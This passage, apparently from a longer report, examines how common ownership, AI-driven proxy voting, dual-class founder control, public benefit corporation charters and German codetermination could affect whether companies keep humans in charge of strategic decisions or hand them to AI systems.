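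To test this, Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between investment institutions from 1990 to 2010. When two fund managers merge, companies that had different shareholders come to share one, for reasons probably unrelated to the companies' automation plans. The researchers followed 1,923 patent-holding companies and used software to identify which patents described automation.

After a merger gave a company more owners in common with local employers, its chance of producing an automation patent in a given year rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 43.1%. Its employment also grew more slowly. Companies that came to share owners only with employers elsewhere showed no significant change in automation patenting or employment growth.

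The lack of an effect elsewhere is good evidence for the wage explanation. But the response is very large for a modest change in ownership, and the software misclassified more than a fifth of the patents in a test. Patents also measure what companies invent, which may differ from what they install. And the model assumes that managers take their investors' other holdings into account without showing how they come to do so.

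The mechanism applies to work that employs many people in one area. It could encourage companies to replace clerks with AI, but it gives them little reason to replace a board of ten directors.

Common ownership might even slow the delegation of decisions to AI. In the earlier example, two washing machine makers each earned $10 million less once both had stopped reviewing their AI systems' decisions. An investor with equal stakes in both would want them to keep reviewing those decisions. But if stopping raised both companies' profits, the same investor would want both to stop.

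### Investors that vote with AI

Activists need the votes of large institutions, and some of those institutions are starting to use AI to decide how to vote. In January 2026 one of the largest financial institutions in the United States announced that it would stop using outside proxy advisers and rely on an internal AI system to guide its votes. Sadowsky (2026) considers what this means for boards in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*.

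Institutional investors have long had more votes than they can study. A fund manager with shares in 5,000 companies that each put ten questions to shareholders a year has 50,000 votes to cast. Proxy advisers became powerful because they studied these questions for investors. Many investors had therefore delegated much of their judgment before AI arrived, though to firms staffed by people.

Sadowsky argues that AI moves the judgment to whoever designs the system, chooses its data and decides when a person may overrule it. Those choices are harder for outsiders to see than a proxy adviser's voting policy. She imagines a system that confuses a company's chair with someone of the same name who was involved in a scandal. The system also marks down the board for delaying a change of chief executive, because it missed the explanation for the delay. The board learns of the errors only from the vote.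 Sadowsky is a company director and her example is hypothetical, but a board would have trouble correcting a mistake it didn't know about.

This could matter to a board that wants people to make its decisions. Suppose the washing machine maker's directors reject an AI system's advice to close the factory. The $20 million loss appears in the accounts every year. Their reasons, such as the cost of reopening the plant if demand recovers, may appear once in a long report or only in a conversation with investors. A voting system that gives more weight to the figures than to the reasons would count the decision against the directors. A well-designed system could instead find explanations that a busy analyst would have missed.

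Sharing a model could also make investors' mistakes more alike. Competing proxy advisers sometimes disagree, but if several large institutions relied on the same model, any bias in how it weighs jobs against profits could influence board elections at thousands of companies.

Managers can already use AI to write proposals, and directors can use it to review them. If the investors who judge the directors also rely on AI, people at every level could stop examining decisions. Each group might assume that another was still checking.

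Nobody has yet shown that using AI to decide votes makes investors more favorable to companies that delegate control to AI. Investors vote mainly on who sits on the board, and most of those elections have only one candidate for each seat. Contests between a board and an activist are rare and can be worth billions of dollars, so institutions have good reason to have their own staff study them. If a founder holds most of the votes, activists and institutions cannot remove the board.

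## Dual-class shares and founder control

Dual-class shares give some shareholders more votes per share than others. Usually, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with ten. Both kinds pay the same dividend. Founders can then sell most of a company and still choose all its directors. Since no buyer or activist can outvote them, founders have more leeway than the directors of a widely held company.

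### How a tenth of the equity can outvote the rest

Suppose the founder of the washing machine maker owns 10 million of its 100 million shares, and hers carry ten votes each. She has 100 million votes and everyone else has 90 million, so 10% of the equity gives her 52.6% of the votes. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the equity, all in ten-vote shares, has this fraction of the votes:

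10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose a founder holds a fraction *f* of a company's equity in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote. She has a majority of the votes once 10*f* is larger than 1 − *f*, so she needs just over one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes a share, she would need about 4.8%.

| Founder's share of the equity | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per share | Founder's part of the factory's $20 million annual loss |
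|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% | $1 million |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% | $2 million |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% | $4 million |
| 51% | 51% | 91.2% | $10.2 million |

Suppose keeping a factory open loses a company $20 million a year. If all shares have equal votes, a founder needs more than half the equity for a majority, so she bears more than half the loss. If her shares have ten votes each and all others have one, she can keep the factory open with 10% of the equity, losing $2 million a year while the other shareholders lose $18 million. Dual-class shares likewise make it cheaper for her to insist that people make the big decisions, or to act on any other preference, including one for handing those decisions to AI too early.

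Dual-class shares have spread quickly. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) examined 3,290 US companies that had gone public since 2000. The proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and since 2020 most technology companies have listed this way. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Elon Musk owned about 42% of the equity and controlled more than 80% of the votes. Anthropic also planned to give its founders extra votes before it listed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

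### Founders, managers and families

Founder control means that founders can outvote all other shareholders, even if they don't run the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept a majority of the votes.

Many other founders run companies they do not control. Some dominate through their personal brand (Aggarwal and Eldar, 2026, *Disproportionate Influence*), but that works only while investors believe in them. Musk leads both a company he controls and one he does not, Tesla, which has a single class of shares. In 2025 he said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla if shareholders could then oust him.

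Heirs who take over a family company may not share the founder's views or abilities. According to *Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023), mainly family and media companies once used dual-class shares, and technology founders adopted them later. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of large and medium-sized US companies from 2001 to 2017, in which a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies. Much of the older evidence therefore describes families that owned newspapers or broadcasters. It may be a poor guide to how a technology founder will treat AI.

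### Whether unequal votes protect managers

To test whether chief executives last longer where shareholders have little say, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) matched 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the dual-class companies, the median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the company went public, compared with 4.4 years at the others. Adams and Ferreira report that takeovers account for the whole difference. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, chief executives left at almost the same rate in both groups, between 7% and 8% a year. Adams and Ferreira's own, larger sample also shows no sign that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies.

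Unequal voting rights therefore seem to protect companies from buyers without protecting chief executives from dismissal. This is weak evidence about founders' power, because the chief executive is often someone else. In another study, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class listings. If a founder used her control to fire a hired chief executive, the dismissal would still count in the turnover figures.

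Acquisitions give better evidence of what insiders do when investors object. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, compared dual-class companies in which insiders (officers and directors) held a far larger share of the votes than of the equity with others in which the gap was small. Managers sometimes withdraw an acquisition in response to a sharp fall in their company's shares when the deal is announced. Among the worst-received deals, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3% where the gap was smallest and 0.6% where it was largest. Only 24 of the 434 deals were withdrawn, so the exact figures are uncertain.

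Buying a company is a strategic decision, so this case resembles that of a founder whose investors disagree with her about AI. She could ignore investors who want an AI system to choose which factories to close, and just as easily ignore those who think the system isn't ready.

### What other shareholders pay

Masulis and colleagues also looked for signs that insiders were spending other people's money. They followed 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, in which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity. Their measure was the ratio between the two. When that ratio was higher by about two, which is one standard deviation:

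- an extra dollar of cash in the company added about 8 cents less to its market value, presumably because investors expected insiders to waste some of it;
- the chief executive earned about $1 million a year more, where the average was $3.5 million.

The share price also reacted worse to acquisitions, by about one percentage point for a similar increase in the gap.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, examined insiders' votes and equity separately rather than as a ratio. They found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders had more of the votes. When they tried to allow for the fact that companies choose their own share structure, the effect of equity mostly survived, but the effect of votes mostly disappeared. The harm may therefore come less from a founder's large vote than from how little she loses by using it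 badly. Masulis and colleagues' ratio can't be used to test this, because it rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell equity.

In nearly all of this research, it is hard to separate the effects of dual-class shares from the reasons companies adopt them. A founder whose company is in great demand can insist on shares with ten votes each, and the company may then do well because it was good to begin with. Gompers and colleagues tried to address this by using facts such as whether a company bore a person's name to predict which companies would have dual-class shares. But a company named after someone is more likely to have a founder or family in charge, which can affect its value directly.

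### How the bargain changes with age

The balance of costs and benefits seems to shift as a company gets older. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) matched US dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones and compared their Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the year they listed, dual-class companies were worth 14% more by this measure. The premium then faded, and after seven to nine years they were worth less than their matches.

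The early premium came mainly from companies whose founders were relatively young and still in management. Cremers and colleagues suggest that investors valued these founders' vision and were willing to leave them alone. Later, founders sold shares but kept their votes. Over eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% of the equity, and the gap between their votes and their equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The companies whose gap widened lost the most value. Cremers and colleagues accept another explanation for the early premium, that companies in high demand got both a high price and the share structure their founders wanted.

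This pattern supports an argument Bebchuk and Kastiel make in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public, but doubt that she will still be the best decades later. When Snap listed in 2017, its founders were 26 and 28 and could expect to control it for fifty years.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders rarely give up control voluntarily. Suppose equal votes would let the washing machine maker find a better leader and raise its value by $500 million. The founder, with 10% of the equity, would gain $50 million. If being in charge is worth $80 million to her, she will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on $450 million.

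Their remedy is a sunset clause, a term in the charter that turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones on a set date or after a set event. They propose a limit of ten or fifteen years, which shareholders independent of the founder could vote to extend. Many companies already have weaker clauses. Kim and Michaely found in 2019 that most sunset clauses companies adopt are ineffective. The shares typically convert only if the founder transfers them or sells most of her stake, and she can avoid doing either. Cremers and colleagues find that only about 20% of dual-class companies switch to equal votes per share within a decade of listing.

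A sunset clause would remove a founder who no longer ran the company well, but it would also end a founder's resistance to delegating control to AI. If the washing machine maker listed in 2026 with a ten-year clause, its founder would have to ask outside shareholders in 2036 to let her keep control. By then AI may be much better at planning factories, and the shareholders could agree only on the condition that she use it.

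### Innovation and long-term projects

The best evidence in favor of founder control comes from companies that changed their share structure. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) studied 186 US companies that adopted dual-class shares and 224 that gave them up between 1971 and 2022. It compared each company with others that kept the same structure throughout.

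Companies' Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group in the year they adopted dual-class shares. That gain was essentially gone after ten years, but their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, rose and stayed higher. Companies that gave up dual-class shares had a lasting fall in patent output.

Kim and colleagues explain this with a model in which a founder decides how much effort to put into projects that are worth little outside her company. With equal votes, shareholders can let her do the work and then dismiss her, so she holds back. With dual-class shares she works harder, partly because she expects to enjoy the benefits of control later. In the model, she takes for herself a fraction of the company's cash flow that grows with time *t*:

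φ × (1 − e^(−τ*t*))

φ is the largest share of the cash flow she will ever take, and τ sets how fast she approaches it. If φ is 20% and τ is 0.1, she takes about 8% of the cash flow after five years and 17% after twenty. Her extra effort outweighs what she takes early on, but it may not later.

These benefits can include non-monetary ones, such as avoiding the unpleasant task of closing a factory, and Kim and colleagues mention founders with "altruistic preferences". A founder who keeps people in charge because she thinks it is right would fit the model, since she is using the company's profits for something she values. Kim and colleagues also find that when sales are weak, older dual-class companies adjust their investment less to their prospects than other companies of the same age do, which they interpret as reluctance to shrink. This suggests that the washing machine maker's founder would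 be slow to close her fifth factory.

Comparing companies before and after a change is better than comparing different companies, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. But founders chose when to switch. A founder who was secretly planning a big research program might have adopted dual-class shares to protect it, and the plan would then partly explain the patents. Kim and colleagues checked their result on company value with 22 companies that switched in the early 1980s, when the New York Stock Exchange banned dual-class shares and its rivals did not. Relative to similar companies that could not switch, the companies that could gained about as much value as in the main study. This check strengthens the finding on value but not the one on patents.

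If founder control encourages ambitious technical projects, it may also encourage founders to try AI early. More patents are not evidence that people have kept control of strategic decisions.

### Protecting the founder's discretion

Dual-class shares protect a founder's discretion rather than any particular policy. Suppose the washing machine maker's founder promises that people will always decide which factories to close. Investors cannot make her break the promise, but she may choose to break it herself because she has come to trust her AI system or is tired of reading its proposals.

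Founder control makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions. A founder who wants people in charge can resist competitive pressure for longer than an ordinary board, while one who wants AI in charge can hand over control sooner, because she chooses the directors who might object and shareholders cannot replace them.

A founder who fought for ten votes a share might gladly give her managers' decisions to an AI system, though she seems unlikely to give up her own. Managers argue, leak information and resign, and a system that carried out her wishes would let her run the company with fewer of them. That would concentrate control in one person and leave fewer people to notice if the system began to shape her choices. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning about real authority also applies to her, since she gains less from checking the system's proposals as they improve.

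Other shareholders still have some legal protection, mainly against deals in which the founder has a personal interest. If she made the washing machine maker buy its AI system from another company she owned, the other shareholders could sue. Delaware weakened this protection in 2025. A new law limits the term "controlling stockholder" to shareholders with at least a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board, according to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025). Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect Delaware's recent changes to let controllers take more for themselves, at an even larger cost to investors. Courts would have little basis to intervene if a founder simply preferred AI's judgment to her directors'.

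### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how far a founder can go against investors' wishes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the equity. In 2021 he renamed the company and invested heavily in the "metaverse", a network of virtual worlds. In 2022 the metaverse division lost $13.7 billion and Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds. Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed the dual-class shares. In October 2022 one shareholder, Altimeter Capital, published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse.

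At a widely held company, a letter like that after such a fall would have threatened a contest for board seats. Zuckerberg had no reason to fear one, but he still cut 11,000 jobs within weeks and announced another 10,000 cuts the following spring. A low share price can influence even a founder whom nobody can remove, because it reduces his own wealth and the value of the shares he pays his staff with. But Zuckerberg's votes let him choose which demands to meet, and he did not accept the limit on the metaverse. The division's losses grew to $17.7 billion in 2024.

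Zuckerberg has used this freedom to move faster on AI than many investors wanted. Meta's shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025, after the company announced plans to spend even more on AI. Meta has also handed some decisions to AI. NPR, citing internal documents, reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of whether changes to its apps could harm users or their privacy. Human reviewers previously had to approve these changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. Automating the reviews delegates decisions as well as work, and some of those decisions had protected the public, though none would set the company's direction.

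It is harder to say whether Meta has moved faster than companies without a controlling founder. In April 2025 Zuckerberg predicted that AI would do perhaps half of Meta's software development within a year. At the same event Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, estimated that AI already wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Both were loose remarks about programming rather than strategy. Adams and Ferreira list whether dual-class shares make companies more "agile" as an open research question. Meta does show that founder control does not prevent delegation when the founder favors it.

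The clearest examples of owners passing up profit are Craigslist's free advertisements and Philip Wrigley's refusal to install lights for the Chicago Cubs. The owners had firm views about what their organizations were for and enough votes to act on them. A founder with equally firm views about human judgment could probably refuse to delegate control to AI for as long as the company could afford to.

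### Succession

Wrigley died in 1977, and his family sold the team in 1981. The new owner ended Wrigley's policy by installing lights in 1988.

A founder may also become unable to make decisions before anyone replaces her. Sumner Redstone controlled the media company Viacom through dual-class shares, although public investors owned about 90% of its equity. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Bebchuk and Kastiel describe how investors had no influence over the fight for control that followed. A founder in that condition could not review an AI system's proposals, but her votes would still protect whoever acted in her name. If those people relied on the system, it could end up running the company, protected by a share structure meant for a human visionary.

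Heirs can also sell, as Redstone's family did in 2025 when it handed control to the media company Skydance. A founder who is willing to sell can supply the votes, so dual-class companies are not always hard to buy. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 established US companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar single-class companies.

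A founder who wants humans to remain in charge after she is gone would have to bind her successors. She could write the rule into the company's charter and require separate majorities of the high-vote and ordinary shares to change it. Neither her heirs nor outside investors could then drop the rule alone. It would also bind the founder, which may make her hesitate. The rule would fail if both groups of shareholders decided it was too expensive, or if both sold their shares to a single buyer.

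## Benefit-corporation charters

Benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh other interests against profit. Their charters thus change what directors must aim for, whereas dual-class shares protect a founder's discretion. About 40 US states allow benefit corporations. Delaware introduced its version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted it.

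### What the directors must do

Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one public benefit, meaning a positive effect (or a reduced negative effect) on people, communities or interests other than its shareholders. The directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its goals, how it measures progress towards them and how far it has met them.

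Suppose the washing machine maker becomes a PBC and names skilled work in its factory towns as its public benefit. Its board must then weigh the $20 million that the fifth factory loses each year against the interests of the workers and the town. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. The directors could keep the plant, close it, or close it and pay for retraining, and any of these would probably be lawful.

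A decision meets the standard if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, considers this protection very similar to what the business judgment rule gives directors of ordinary corporations.

### Who can take them to court

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. The washing machine maker is worth $2.5 billion, so its shareholders would need $50 million of shares to sue if it were unlisted and $2 million if it were listed.

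The factory's workers could not sue as workers, even though the charter names their jobs as its purpose, but a union pension fund with enough shares could. A shareholder who wins may still gain nothing, because neglecting a public benefit often costs shareholders no money. Directors also face little personal risk. In Dammann's comparison of PBC charters with those of ordinary companies, all 17 PBCs had a clause freeing directors from paying damages for carelessness.

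Lawsuits over the balancing duty have been very rare, and no well-known case has found directors in breach of it. People who feel misled by a PBC have to rely on other laws. In 2021 a customer sued Allbirds, a shoe company and PBC, under New York consumer law, arguing that it had exaggerated how well it treated the environment and the sheep that supplied its wool. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year.

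### Freedom to refuse, and freedom to delegate

A benefit charter could still help a board that wants to keep decisions with people. Unlike Craigslist's directors in *eBay v. Newmark*, the directors of a PBC may openly give up some profit for other aims. They could record workers' interests as their reason for rejecting an AI system's plan, without having to pretend that shareholders would gain.

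The extra legal freedom that a PBC's directors have is small in day-to-day business, where courts rarely interfere with any board, but it matters more when the company is for sale. Despite the *Revlon* duty to get the best price, the directors could probably accept a lower offer from a buyer who would keep people in charge, since the statute's balancing duty has no exception for sales. Shareholders would still have to approve a merger, and many would object to the lower price.

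The charter may have more effect by changing what directors believe about their duties. If the chief executive of a public benefit corporation took as strict a view of the duty to make money as Krafton's did, the company's lawyers could point to a statute that requires the board to consider more than profit.

None of this requires a board to refuse to delegate decisions to AI. The balancing duty concerns whose interests a decision serves, and a board that hands decisions to AI can claim to serve the same interests. If the washing machine maker's AI system found a way to save more jobs than its human planners could, the stated benefit would be a reason to follow the system. A medical PBC might likewise conclude that AI chooses drug projects better than its scientists do, and that patients would suffer if people kept making those choices.

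Giving directors more freedom can also have drawbacks unrelated to AI. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, cite research by Bennett, Stulz and Wang on Nevada, which gave managers more room to pursue aims other than shareholders' wealth. The research found that the affected listed companies then had weaker governance and invested less.

### How shareholders can end the policy

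Shareholders elect a PBC's directors and can replace them, as in an ordinary company. The washing machine maker could therefore give up no more profit than before without attracting a buyer or an activist. A hostile buyer could acquire the company, convert it back to an ordinary corporation, stop giving up profit and sell it for more. Dammann calls a PBC that sacrifices substantial profits an obvious target for such a takeover.

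Delaware made it easier to drop PBC status in 2020. Until then, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to become a PBC or stop being one. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that that year's amendments removed this requirement. They also ended the right of shareholders who opposed a conversion to have the company buy their shares at an appraised price. A company can now convert with a board resolution and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

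Shares that are not voted count against a proposal to leave the benefit-corporation form, so if 80% of the shares vote, the proposal needs 62.5% of the votes cast. But the holders of just over a third of the shares can no longer block a company from leaving, as they once could. In a paper written after that rule changed, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon conclude that listed public benefit corporations will probably operate like any other listed company unless their charters contain more definite and enforceable purposes.

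Few charters make leaving harder. Dammann examined all 19 operating companies that had traded publicly as PBCs by the end of 2023.

| Protection | Number of the 19 listed PBCs |
|---|---|
| Charter requires more than a simple majority to drop or change the public benefit | 4 |
| Dual-class shares | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Charter makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit | 0 |

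Of the 15 companies that let a simple majority change their public benefit, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to protect a clause. Inexperience may explain some of the omissions, since most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one PBC's IPO, and the more experienced firms tended to write stronger protections. The companies may also have wanted to be able to drop the commitment.

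Dual-class shares protect a company's public-benefit commitment only while the founder supports it. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, promising a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of xAI's progress and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI.

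The change attracted so little notice that a year later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still naming xAI as an example of an AI company with this structure. Nothing suggests that xAI gave up the structure to hand decisions to AI. But if a company can drop its public commitments without its competitors noticing, it is unlikely to lose customers or staff as a result.

### Veeva's conversion

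Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC), in February 2021. About 99% of the votes cast were in favor. Insiders held shares with ten votes each, but even if they cast half the votes, about 98% of the other votes must have supported the change.

Veeva's shareholders gave up little by agreeing to make it a PBC. At the same meeting, they voted to end its staggered board, and in 2023 a sunset clause in the charter converted the ten-vote shares into ordinary ones. Shareholders therefore have more power over the directors than they had before Veeva became a PBC, and could use that power if the balancing duty became expensive.

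Veeva's charter names two public benefits: making the industries it serves more productive and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. These could conflict over AI. Software that let a drug company run with fewer people might serve the first benefit, but using it to shrink Veeva's own staff would harm the second. The charter leaves the directors to decide which matters more. Becoming a benefit corporation changed the directors' legal duty and added a report to shareholders, but it is hard to identify a major decision that it changed.

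### Etsy and the B Corp label

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps. A B Corp is a company of any legal form that B Lab, a private nonprofit, has certified as meeting certain social and environmental standards. Twelve of Dammann's 19 companies had this certification, either directly or through subsidiaries. The certification describes a company's record when B Lab assessed it and does not bind the directors afterwards.

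The online craft market Etsy earned B Lab's certificate in 2012 and kept it when it listed its shares in 2015, but never became a benefit corporation. In May 2017 the investment firm Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of the shares, published a letter criticizing Etsy's spending. Etsy replaced its chief executive the same day, and within two months had announced it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a benefit corporation to keep its certificate, but Etsy decided against this and let the certificate lapse. By the end of the year its share price had nearly doubled.

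Benefit-corporation status would probably not have changed the outcome. Under the rules of the time, conversion required the support of two-thirds of the shares. If the company had converted, its directors could have defended a larger staff in court, but Black-and-White had not sued them. It threatened their standing with shareholders, whose voting rights would have stayed the same after conversion.

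### How many there are, and who funds them

Nobody has a complete count of benefit corporations, because most states do not publish one. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed nearly 7,000 in 13 jurisdictions, not including Delaware. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, though only about 1,000 were in good standing with the state. Chen and Mezzanotti obtained Delaware's records and found that more than 6,000 public benefit corporations had registered there by the end of 2024. They made up about 1% of new corporations, peaking at 1.3% in 2020.

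Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not seem to put investors off. Of the Delaware startups that began between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of the others. The gap narrowed to about three percentage points when Chen and Mezzanotti excluded companies that converted after founding. PBCs were also at least as likely to go public as other startups with the same investors.

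The PBC form may not itself attract money. *The Future or Fancy?*, an earlier study by Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, suggested that PBC status may be only a secondary factor for venture investors. Chen and Mezzanotti find that its appeal depends on who is investing. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they raised a fund with social aims. When states told their public pension funds to consider only financial returns, PBCs' share of local venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%.

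A company that promised to keep people in charge of its decisions might similarly attract investors who wanted that, then lose them if the idea went out of fashion. The PBCs in these figures also rarely had to show what they would give up for their stated purpose. An investor who backs a startup that promises healthy fast food may react differently when a mature company refuses to close a plant that loses $20 million a year.

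### Whether they behave differently

There is little evidence on how PBCs behave. Chen and Mezzanotti find that PBCs are more likely than other startups to file patents for green technology, but no more likely to file patents in general. This is consistent with PBCs pursuing their stated aims. But founders who care about the environment are more likely both to choose the PBC form and to work on green technology, so the charter itself may have had no effect. Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs deliver on their promises.

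Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than 10% of early benefit corporations had produced the reports that the law required. Compliance may have improved since then, because the form was new at the time. Most states' laws set no specific penalty for failing to report. Compliance is harder to check in Delaware, which requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders but not to the public.

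The reports may not reveal much anyway. Horton (2019) finds that state rules give companies too little guidance on how to describe their social performance. In Delaware, the board chooses the goals and how to measure them. A board that had stopped reviewing its AI system's proposals could truthfully report how many people the company employed and how much water its machines saved, without disclosing how it made its decisions.

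### What a charter would have to say about AI

A company's charter could name human control over strategic decisions as its public benefit. This would probably fit Delaware's definition of a public benefit, especially if the charter explained how human control would help workers or communities. But the board would only have to balance that benefit against profit and other interests, so the charter would need firmer terms to require directors to keep humans in control.

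| Charter term | Effect | Who could probably sue |
|---|---|---|
| Human control is a public benefit | Directors must weigh it | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million if the company is listed |
| Failing to balance the benefit counts as bad faith | Directors could have to pay damages | The same shareholders |
| AI may not make certain decisions | Directors may not delegate them | Any shareholder |
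| An outside body checks the company's progress every year, and the company publishes the result | Outsiders can see whether review is real | Any shareholder |
| Changing these terms takes 80% of the votes | Owners of just over 20% can block a change | Any shareholder |

The Delaware Code expressly allows a PBC's charter to include the bad-faith term and to require outside certification and public reports. The bad-faith term would worry directors most, and some good candidates might refuse to serve. Any Delaware company, PBC or not, can ban delegation in its charter, since a charter may limit directors' powers. Becoming a PBC would mainly make the ban easier to defend as part of the company's purpose.

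A ban would be hard to word. If the washing machine maker's charter required the board to approve every plant closure, directors could comply by signing whatever the AI system proposed. The charter would do better to require evidence of a real review. It could require the company to employ a minimum number of qualified planners and have them write their own assessment of each closure before they see the system's. It could also require the planted-error test that Pistillo and colleagues suggest, with the results in the yearly report.

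Such rules would cost money and could become outdated. A planner's independent assessment might be valuable in 2027 but a waste of time in 2040, and an 80% requirement would make the assessment hard to remove. A sensible charter might let a simple majority change the details while protecting the principle more strongly.

These rules would be as hard to enforce as directors' other duties. The employees who prepare the board's papers would probably be the first to know that the board had stopped reviewing proposals, but they could sue only if they owned shares.

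## Codetermination: workers on boards and works councils

In much of continental Europe, employees have legal rights over company decisions even if they own no shares, an arrangement called codetermination. Employees may elect some of the directors, and they may elect a works council, which deals with the managers of a single workplace. Germany has the best-studied version of both. Because these rights come from statute, shareholders cannot vote them away as they can benefit-corporation status, and a buyer of the company is normally bound by them too.

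### Seats on the board

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. According to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones. Even when workers elect half, shareholders can still outvote them, because shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. The main exception is coal, iron and steel, where workers and shareholders have full parity on the supervisory boards of large companies.

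The supervisory board must reserve some kinds of decision for its own approval. It could add any plan to let an AI system choose which plants to close to that list, but worker directors cannot do this without support from the shareholders' side. A single member can, however, demand that managers report to the board. A worker director at the washing machine maker could ask how many of the AI system's proposals the managers had rejected in the past year.

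Few worker directors try to influence strategy. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, gathered surveys and interviews from several countries. Fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives reported any influence over strategy, investment or outsourcing. Swedish representatives were almost silent when boards discussed strategy, though very active on working conditions. An Austrian representative said that running the company was management's job and added, "I don't interfere with that." Some representatives defer because they would lose a vote, and others because they think workers do well when the company does.

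A Finnish representative complained that managers had already decided by the time the matter reached the board. AI could make this problem worse by moving a factory's orders elsewhere before managers propose closing the factory.

### What a works council can stop

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. It is separate from the trade unions, which negotiate pay for whole industries. The employer only has to consult the council on some matters but needs its agreement on others. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026) describes this need for agreement as a veto.

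The works council's veto covers AI systems that can monitor employees' performance or behavior, according to the CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026). That includes many systems, because most office software records who did what. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The law firm Covington, in *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), warns employers that these proceedings often cause long delays, and that a works council can ask a labor court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use.

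| What the company wants to do | Worker directors | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| Install AI that can monitor employees | Can ask for a report | Has to agree, unless the conciliation committee overrules it |
| Use AI to set rules for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Can ask for a report | Has to agree to the rules, with the same exception |
| Let AI plan production or investment | Can ask for a report, and vote if the board has reserved the matter | Has a right to information and consultation |
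| Close a plant | Can usually vote, but shareholders can outvote them | Can delay the closure and obtain compensation for workers |

An AI system that recommends closing the fifth factory would mostly forecast costs and demand, so the works council could not veto its use. But if the system also used records of individual workers' output, the company would need the council's consent to use it. A rule meant to protect privacy would then let the council bargain over a system used for strategic decisions.

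A works council can also go to court when an employer ignores its rights, whereas a Delaware company's employees must own shares to challenge its board. But a works council has no legal say over how carefully directors read their board papers.

### Why economists expected investment to fall

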